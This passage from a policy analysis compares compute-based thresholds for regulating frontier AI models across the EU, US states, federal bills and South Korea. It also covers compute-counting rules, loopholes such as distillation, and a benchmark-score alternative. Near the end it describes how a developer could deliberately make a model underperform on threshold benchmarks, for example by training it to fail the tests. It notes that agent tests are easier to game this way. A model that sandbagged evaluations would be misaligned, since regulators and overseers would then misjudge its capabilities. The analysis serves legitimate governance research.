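4. **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

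The statute calls for an audit of the developer's compliance, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it the same way. The auditor does not have to test any models. In the example of the promised uplift trial, the auditor would look for evidence that the trial took place and that the published summary matched the result. If the framework promised no trial, the auditor could report full compliance. Press coverage has made the audit sound more like a test of the models than it is. For example, the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reports that the law enables "independent inspections of AI systems".

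Under the European Code, independent evaluators normally test the model itself, so they may discover a capability that the developer's staff missed, whereas an Illinois auditor is more likely to discover that the developer skipped a step it should have taken. The audit still improves on California's approach, in which outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company chooses to publish. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. How much the audits reveal will depend on the quality of the auditors and how much the developers redact, and nobody can judge either before the first reports appear in 2028.

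### Federal bills and preemption

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would go much further than any of the state laws. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over information that could include the system's code and weights. They could not deploy a system unless they complied.

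Under this bill, which Congress has not passed, a government department would choose and organise the tests, including classified ones, instead of the developer. Developers would have to take part in the programme before deploying a system, but they would not have to pass the tests. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight based on what it learned.

Congress could also remove the state laws without putting a testing duty in their place, because a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law (federal preemption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes as "aimed at limiting state AI regulation". The order directed the Justice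 Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them.

An executive order cannot override a state statute, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The order also did not stop the states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month and its amendments in March 2026, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* described federal action on AI regulation as still absent when the Illinois law passed. A single federal statute could still preempt all three laws.

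California and New York may let a developer follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's, if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. Illinois has a similar clause that covers its whole Act, but it is harder to satisfy because the federal rules must also require independent audits that are equivalent or stricter. If a federal law only required developers to publish a framework, Illinois developers would still need an audit unless Congress expressly overrode the state law or a court found that the two conflicted.

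### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's national assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it concerns industrial policy, the labelling of AI-generated content and "high-impact" uses such as medical care and recruitment. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold that the government sets by decree, which is 10^26 operations. To be covered, a system must also meet the decree's conditions on how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights.

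A company responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Unlike the American state laws, which leave risk assessment to the company's published policy, the Act requires it directly. But Article 32 does not prescribe red-teaming or any other test of the model. A company could hardly assess a powerful model properly without testing it, but the Act does not specify how much testing is enough.

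Few other countries have gone even that far. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules in jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that only 22% of the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI were in binding law. No jurisdiction they surveyed outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Many had set up bodies to study or test models, but almost all lacked the power to act on what they found.

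### The thresholds compared

All figures in the table are training compute, in operations. The table lists the duties of the developers with the heaviest obligations under each instrument.

| Jurisdiction and instrument | Threshold | Main duty above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 55 | 10^25 (rebuttable presumption) | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
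| US: Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Report training plans, security measures and red-teaming results | Revoked January 2025 |
| US: AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26, closed models | Obtain a licence to export weights; no testing duty | Rescission announced May 2025; not enforced |
| US: AI Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 | Take part in a federal evaluation programme before deployment | Introduced September 2025; not enacted |
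| California: SB 1047 | 10^26 and $100 million training cost | Assess the model before release; annual outside audit | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California: SB 53 | 10^26; full duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow own framework; publish summaries of risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 |
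| Illinois: SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53, plus an annual outside audit of compliance | Takes effect January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, Article 32 | 10^26, with further conditions | Assess and reduce risks; report the results to the ministry | In force since January 2026 |

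## How is training compute counted, and what escapes the count?

A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations applies equally to all developers only if they count operations the same way. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, and one of its recitals gives three examples of what to include: pre-training (the long first run that gives a model its general abilities), fine-tuning (later, shorter training on selected data) and generating synthetic data (training examples produced by a model). In July 2025 the European Commission added detailed counting rules in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models.

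### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers may use any method that is accurate enough, and the annex describes two. The hardware method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (not parameters), L is the time they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is the utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips reach.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second, and utilisation is 40%:

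16,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP per second

The run uses about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so it passes the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days and the Californian threshold of 10^26 FLOP after about 183.

Utilisation is the hardest input to estimate. Chips are idle while waiting for data or for one another, and before the run starts the developer can only predict how often this will happen. At 50% utilisation, the same chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in less than 15 days. To set the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission studied eight small models, and it assumed 50% utilisation for the two to which it applied the hardware method.

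The architecture method multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in each full pass, forward and backward. For a dense language model, this is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, the estimate used in earlier sections. The method requires no records of chip use, but the short formula doesn't fit every design, and for an image generator the Commission used chip-hours instead.

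The two methods can give different totals. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. The guidelines exclude this repeated work from the total, but a hardware estimate can include it unless the developer removes it. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) found no standard way of measuring compute across different kinds of model and recommended that developers report both estimates, though the Commission asks for only one.

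Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer that trains this way may save time and money, but it does not lower its compute count.

### What goes into the total

The Commission's general rule for the 10^25 threshold is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For models below the systemic-risk class, only the compute that directly updates the parameters counts. The table shows how the guidelines treat particular activities under the broader rule.

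| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public cannot access | Yes, including data the developer discards |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
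| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating data | No |

Compute spent on discarded work sometimes counts. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to make the selection. If a data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards the results, the compute does not count, because the experiment improved the model only through what the staff learned. By the same reasoning, a pre-training run that a developer abandons and restarts from scratch should not count, though the guidelines do not list that case.

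The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer reports the figure to two significant digits, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and documents its assumptions. Because of the 30% margin, a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. In the example with 16,000 chips, the training run enters this uncertain range below the threshold around day 14.

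The first estimate is due before the main pre-training run starts, and a figure above 10^25 starts the two-week notification period. If the figure is lower, the developer must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute. Erben and colleagues think that developers usually know whether a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. They based this on limited public information, since companies disclose little about their planning.

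Monitoring continues after release, because the Commission treats everything the same developer does to a model after pre-training starts as part of one life cycle. If a developer releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses another 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning (training by reward), the model crosses the threshold on the Commission's reading. A developer could dispute this, since the recital refers to work done "prior to deployment".

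California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The count includes integer operations, so a developer could not avoid it by training with integer arithmetic. However, the definition does not mention synthetic data, and the statute sets no method of estimation or margin of error. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for training and another 2 × 10^25 to generate private training data would report 1.1 × 10^26 to the EU, but could argue in California that it had stayed below 10^26.

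Leaving compute out of the count matters more in California than in the EU, because the European Commission can still designate a model that falls below the threshold. California legislators narrowed their bill to exclude foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### When a modifier becomes the developer

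Companies often adapt models that someone else trained. The AI Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of the modified model. The Commission considers it the provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

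Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of which is about 1.3 × 10^25. To exceed that third, a company would have to train the whole model on about 5.2 trillion more tokens, which would occupy the 16,000 chips in the example for about 23 days. The law would then presume that the modified model also posed systemic risk, and the company would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55, including evaluation. The Commission's reason is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks.

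Many developers do not disclose their training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. If Meta had kept Llama's figure secret, a company adapting the model could have become a provider after using about a quarter of the compute it takes with the figure public.

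The criterion is relative because a given modification takes more compute on a larger model. This can leave a gap near the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using a further 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is above the European threshold, but the second company would not normally count as the provider because it used less than a third of the original compute. The first company's training was below the threshold, and it did not make the change. The guidelines also do not explain how to add up successive modifications by different companies. The Commission could still find that the model had changed significantly, because the one-third figure is only indicative.

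The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". It chose the figure because it expects modifications of this size to change a model significantly, but it cites no experiment to support this.

### Measuring the change in behaviour instead

A regulator could instead test how much the modified model's behaviour differs from the original's. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, sets out two ways to do this.

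Their preferred method gives the original and modified models a capability level in each of four broad cognitive domains, then adds up the absolute differences. If the original has levels of 4, 3, 3 and 2, and the modified model has 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5 (invented figures), the distance between them is 1. The modified model would count as new if the distance exceeded a chosen threshold. Successive changes in the same direction add up under this measure, so a regulator could use it for a chain of modifications by different companies.

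The second method measures how far the two models agree on individual multiple-choice questions. It uses the probability that each model assigned to each option and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means identical choices, and 0 means no more agreement than between two independent models.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour comparing capability levels because general-purpose models are defined by their range of abilities, but this method can miss a narrow change. A company might make a model much better at one dangerous task without changing its overall capability profile much. Comparing answers to questions about that task would be more likely to show the difference. A modification can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests without changing its abilities. The researchers leave measuring such tendencies to future work.

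Both methods take more work than checking a compute figure, and Pacchiardi and colleagues set no cutoff for either because they regard that as a policy decision. They suggest experiments that could make a simpler rule more reliable. These would apply a common type of modification at different strengths to several models, measure how their capabilities change, and test whether compute or another simple quantity predicts the result. Prediction may fail for some modifications, such as quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with less numerical precision and can change behaviour without any further training.

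### Gaining capability without adding to the count

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can make a model more capable than its training compute suggests. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines and was written while the American executive order was still in force, so some of the gaps it describes have since closed or changed.

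If a law counts only the original training run, a developer could train a model to just below the threshold, then continue training it on general data and call that fine-tuning. The American order did not specify whether this further training counted. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above the threshold.

Counting all fine-tuning would close the gap, but Pistillo and Villalobos thought this impractical. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and the Hugging Face repository already held more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They proposed that the law count fine-tuning when a single round, or all rounds combined, exceeded 15% of the original training compute. They derived this figure from a scaling law under which 14.4% more compute reduces a model's error by 2%, about the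 smallest improvement researchers can reliably detect.

The 15% rule's assumption that small amounts of fine-tuning do little for general ability doesn't always hold. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. Post-training has also grown. Erben and colleagues report that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 model went to this stage, well above the proposed 15%. The European and Californian rules now include fine-tuning however small its share of compute, at least when the original developer does it.

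Distillation leaves a larger gap in the count. A smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" and gains abilities that would have taken more compute to develop from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, and they give similar figures for two related techniques that use a trained system to speed up the training of a new one. The estimate is uncertain. In one comparison they reproduce, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of two and a half.

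When one model generates training text for another, the Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private text, but the developer may leave out the compute used to train the first model, the teacher. Suppose a teacher model with 1 trillion parameters took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and then generates 1 trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text requires only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including this text, takes another 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's counted total is therefore 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold.

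Pistillo and Villalobos offer two remedies. A law could cover every student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. New York's original RAISE Act had a similar clause. Alternatively, a law could set a threshold ten times lower for models built by distillation or related techniques (10^24 FLOP in the EU). The first remedy could cover very small models with little ability. It would also be hard to apply when a student was trained on text that a teacher wrote and somebody else posted online. The Commission excludes such text from the count because developers may not be able to tell it from other public text.

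In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Studies cited by Pistillo and Villalobos found savings of 20% to 76%. If a law counted only the continued training, a developer could split the compute across two runs and keep each below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines prevent this by counting the compute used to produce any weights the developer reuses.

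Compute thresholds do not adjust for the compute a developer saves by expanding an existing model. If expansion saves 50%, a developer that uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP in total gets a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU or, more cautiously, to 2 × 10^24. It is hard to see why the law should single out this technique, since any improvement in training methods gives developers more capability for the same compute.

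The fourth technique adds computation at inference, when a trained model answers requests. The model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and select the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on a request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, inference can replace even more training compute, though each request then takes much more computation.

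One proposal would convert the additional inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the count. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used a thousand times the usual computation per request would then count as a model of about 10^26 FLOP. The European guidelines count the inference a model uses to generate private data for its own training, but not the inference it uses to answer customers.

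A conversion rule would need to specify whose use of the model counts. A developer can limit the compute per request on its own service, but anyone who downloads an open model can choose a larger compute budget. The AI Security Institute's cyber tests showed how much more a model can do with a larger budget. A developer that has to estimate its compute before pre-training cannot know what budgets users will choose after release.

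## How well does training compute identify the models that need testing?

A compute threshold is a good filter if the models above it are mostly the ones with capabilities worth testing for. Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds starts from the link between compute and loss, a language model's error in predicting text. Compute predicts loss reliably, but it predicts particular skills much less reliably, and developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of skill.

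### How closely capability follows compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, plotted the loss of 231 language models against their training compute. The chart, which Erben and colleagues reproduce, shows a clear trend toward lower loss in larger training runs.

Regulators care about what a model can do, though, and loss is only a rough guide to that. Erben and colleagues report that compute "weakly correlates" with scores averaged over many tasks, which is enough to forecast results on existing benchmarks but not to predict reliably how a model will do on any one task. Owen's 2024 study, which they cite, predicted models' scores from those of models with a tenth of the compute. The average error was about 6 percentage points for a whole set of reasoning tasks and about 18 points for single tasks. If a regulator starts to worry when a model scores 60% on some test, a forecast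 of 50% with an error of 18 points leaves it unclear whether the model will reach that score. Dangerous capabilities, such as finding a flaw in a particular kind of software, are probably closer to single tasks than to averages.

Much of the spread comes from what developers do after pre-training. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, models used to need about 34 billion parameters to answer 80% correctly. According to Erben and colleagues, fine-tuning on good synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. A model with only 125 million parameters reached 63%. Developers can therefore add a narrow skill with little extra compute, but these small models seem to lack the ability of larger ones to reason across different subjects, which still seems to require a large pre-training run.

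### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the Canadian AI developer Cohere, made the fullest argument against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Some small models outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, does better than Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose parameters anyone can download, the best daily score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years.

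These comparisons use parameter counts, but whether a model meets a compute threshold also depends on how much text it was trained on. Falcon's developer reported 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta about 15 trillion. By the standard formula, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23, so Llama used about a fifth of the compute with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The leaderboard trend has the same weakness. Developers were training small models on more and more text, so part of the rise came from extra compute. Still, a fivefold difference in compute is large for two models released seven months apart.

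Hooker gives three reasons why the same amount of compute now produces a more capable model than it used to. Developers remove duplicates and low-quality text from the training data. They also improve models after pre-training, for instance by teaching them to follow instructions or search for information. Finally, researchers occasionally invent a better architecture, such as the transformer in 2017, and the earlier relationship between compute and performance no longer applies.

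Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based largely on Hooker's essay, adds that researchers have removed a large share of some models' parameters without hurting performance, and have found tasks on which models get worse as training compute grows. It contrasts compute with birth weight, which hospitals use to decide which babies need extra care and which has a direct, well-documented link to harm. Cohere has a commercial interest in which models the law covers, but most of the evidence it cites is published research that others can check.

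Hooker also says that to justify a particular threshold, a regulator would need to know at what scale a dangerous ability appears. Scaling laws reliably predict only loss, she argues, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Some abilities improve fairly predictably, as code generation has over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but others improve erratically. She finds no published justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower figure.

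The American executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six without appearing to be much riskier than earlier models. Galactica-120B, which was trained on scientific text, could also work with biological sequences, but the threshold would probably not have applied to it because such sequences were not its main training data. Within a year, the threshold seems to have covered a model that didn't need testing and missed one that did.

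### How the critique has aged

Parts of Hooker's critique soon became outdated. In July 2024, Hooker worried that thresholds would be "decorative" because no released model had reached 10^26 operations and few would be subject to the European rules. That same month, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 operations. By 2025, Erben and colleagues worried instead that the European threshold covered too many models. Hooker also objected that the laws did not specify how to count compute, but the European Commission's guidelines have since settled much of this.

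Her main claim has held up better. Erben and colleagues defend compute thresholds but accept that pre-training compute has become less correlated with capability as developers put more effort into later training and into reasoning at inference. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes such policies as built on "increasingly unreliable proxies", partly because a unit of compute adds more to capability at some stages of training than at others.

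OpenAI's 2025 models are the clearest evidence that ranking leading models by training compute can put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI has published neither figure. Epoch thought OpenAI got a better return from more reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run, and it expected the next generation to use more compute again. The European filter would fail if a leading model fell below 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch's finding does not show that this happened.

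Inference compute could undermine training-compute thresholds more, because it can improve a model that is already below the threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this threatens the whole approach of regulating by training compute. It also says that performance tends to level off as inference compute grows, and that getting past each plateau takes a lot of research and engineering, so somebody who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly doubts that the European threshold will work for reasoning models unless regulators stretch the meaning of "cumulative" training compute.

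### How quickly a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by r every year. The time until developers need only a tenth as much is

t = log(10) / log(r)

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP when the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 would take about 10^24 in 2026. In 2028 it would take about 10^23, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

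The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, the source of the chart of 231 models, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The table shows what the estimate and both ends of that interval imply for a capability that initially takes 10^25 FLOP.

| Time for the compute needed to halve | Reduction per year | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after two years |
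|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.4 years | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 3.0 × 10^24 |

Even the slowest rate reduces the required compute by more than two-thirds in two years. The rate for useful skills may be faster, because the estimate is based on loss and so omits most of the gains made after pre-training. Hooker cites work by Davidson and colleagues, who found that some post-training techniques improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* claims that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release. These results do not show that the smaller models match GPT-4 on everything, for the reason the GSM8K results illustrate.

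The most advanced models still fall within the law's scope despite this erosion, because developers have tended to put their savings into larger training runs. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The best models therefore keep moving further above a fixed threshold, while the models just below it become more capable every year.

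### What the filter is for

Whether erosion matters depends on whether the regulator wants to detect a dangerous capability when it first appears in any model, or to test every model that has it. Erben and colleagues say the European authorities have yet to decide between these goals. They think compute suits the first and recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds on the same basis. The article, written after Newsom's veto of SB 1047, covers risks that current models do not pose, such as giving an amateur real help in building a biological weapon. It argues that these risks will probably appear first in the largest models, since the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. A regulator would test every model above a threshold set just beyond the current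 generation. If it found nothing dangerous, it could raise the threshold for the next generation.

On this view, a small model that catches up with a large one two years later matters less, because regulators will already have seen the capability. But the small model's developer still has no duty to test it or add safeguards, and by then many more companies can afford to train one like it. Transformer acknowledges that dangerous capabilities will probably spread to smaller models but does not address that problem.

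Defenders also question whether critics have a workable alternative. If governments dropped thresholds and measured danger directly, Transformer argues, every new model would need expensive tests that large companies could afford but start-ups could not. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies able to evaluate models well. It also notes that when developers only have to register a model, a mistake results in some unnecessary paperwork. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly argues that compute remains useful for a first screening but does not govern what happens to a model after training.

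The point about paperwork is convincing for a duty to register or report, but less so for the more expensive duties in Article 55 of the AI Act. It also covers only harmless models that the law includes by mistake, and doesn't address how many dangerous ones the threshold misses.

Transformer's argument about cost is also incomplete, because it assumes the alternative to compute is a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities. A regulator could instead use a few cheap tests of general ability to decide which models need the expensive ones.

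### A threshold based on benchmark scores

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a proposal of this kind in October 2025. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine several benchmark scores into one number and compare it with the number for a reference model. Their worked example uses 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (academic multiple-choice questions), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour), the hardest level of the MATH problem set, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The method has four steps:

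1. Run all the models on all the benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark so that its average and spread are comparable with the others.
2. Apply principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this sum, the first component, as general capability.
3. Choose a reference model that is only just advanced enough to count, and use its result as the threshold.
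4. Put the scores of any new model into the same weighted sum.

With each benchmark score expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, the example gives

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The reference model in the example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. Llama 3.1 405B answered 73.2% of MMLU-Pro, 35.9% of GPQA-diamond, 45.2% of MATH and 82.9% of HumanEval correctly. Its score is 1.90 + 1.17 + 1.04 + 1.64 − 5.25, or about 0.5, which is below the threshold, so it would not count as having the capabilities of the most advanced models. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reach the threshold.

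Comparing these results with training compute gives a small test of the European threshold. The compute figures below come from applying the standard formula to the developers' published parameter and token counts. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so the formula uses only its 37 billion active parameters.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Benchmark score | Reaches 0.99? |
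|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | No | 1.11 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | −0.02 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.83 | Yes |

Of Meta's two models, the one trained with more compute scores higher, but this pattern does not hold across developers. DeepSeek-V3 has the highest score of the four models and used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier. With GPT-4o as the reference, the compute threshold misclassifies three of the four. They are not a random sample, since most leading companies keep their figures secret, and a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous. But the errors go in both directions, so raising or lowering the threshold could not correct all of them.

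### How far to trust the scores

A single number summarizes benchmark results reasonably well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one underlying dimension closely reproduces models' scores on 39 benchmarks. In the Joint Research Centre example, the first component explains 69% of the variation, the second 18% and the third 6%. When Hobbhahn and colleagues left out one benchmark at a time, the models' ranking hardly changed. Its correlation with the original ranking (Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical ranking) stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

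Even with a stable ranking, models close to the threshold are hard to classify. Mistral Large scores 0.94, just short of GPT-4o's 0.99. About three more correct answers on the 198-question GPQA-diamond would have made up the difference.

Other researchers doubt that one dimension is enough. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project on measuring AI abilities, objects that the components change with the models and benchmarks in the sample, and that they are little help in predicting how a model will perform on new tasks. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that a single scale can't account for the results of both people and models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on questions like those in GPQA, while many models show the reverse pattern. The paper's data cover only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark.

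The tests were also hard to run correctly. In the example, DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, comes third from last with a score of −2.66 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, has 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, compared with 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is almost certainly an error in the test or in a value that the researchers filled in statistically. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the example a proof of concept with many known failures, and say that a real version would have to be far more rigorous.

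A developer could deliberately lower its model's score by setting a tight token limit, as happened to DeepSeek-R1 by accident. It could also train the model to fail the chosen tests. The proposal relies partly on reputation to deter this, since companies use the same benchmarks to advertise their models and a low score would put customers off. The proposal would also forbid training on the test questions, prescribe exactly how to run each test, and let the regulator's result override the developer's if the regulator got better performance by the same method. These measures should work fairly well for question-and-answer tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues admit that deliberate underperformance is easier in agent tests, where results depend on the tools and instructions the developer gives the model.

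Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Under the proposal, a benchmark is saturated when the three best models come within one percentage point of its maximum score, because it can then no longer distinguish them. HumanEval had plausibly reached that point by May 2025, before the proposal was published, and MMLU-Pro was close. The reference model also goes out of date quickly. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o for results from February 2025, but wrote that by July OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. If the reference had been o1-preview, an early version of o1, only two models in the example would have qualified instead of nine. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months. A compute threshold needs revision too, but a developer can work out in advance whether its next model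 will cross it.

### Testing to decide whether to test

The proposal largely answers the cost part of Heim and Koessler's objection that a capability threshold is circular. As a rule of thumb, no benchmark should cost more than $1,000 to run or take one skilled person more than three days to set up. Developers would also test in stages. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro, which most developers run anyway, would need no further tests. The next stage would use GPQA-diamond and MATH, with illustrative minimum scores of 40% and 45%, and only the remaining models would take the more expensive agent tests. In the example, the first stage alone would remove 19 of the 33 models and none of the nine that reach the final threshold.

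Developers can estimate compute before training starts, but they can run a benchmark only on a model that is at least partly trained. This is one reason Heim and Koessler regard capability thresholds as a supplement to compute thresholds rather than a replacement.

Like compute, general benchmarks do not measure danger. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that a model behind the frontier may still help with a cyberattack or a weapon, while a very capable one may pose little risk. He proposes adding benchmarks for specific harms, with the more expensive ones reserved for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. Such tests are still immature. Of the 144 safety evaluations in a survey he cites, many cover only a narrow issue, and many consist of questions that a language model wrote, which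 can be unreliable.

European law already allows both measures. With properly run tests, Meta could have argued that Llama 3.1 405B was not among the most capable models, and the Commission could have designated DeepSeek-V3 despite its lower compute.

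## Where should the compute line be, and who moves it?

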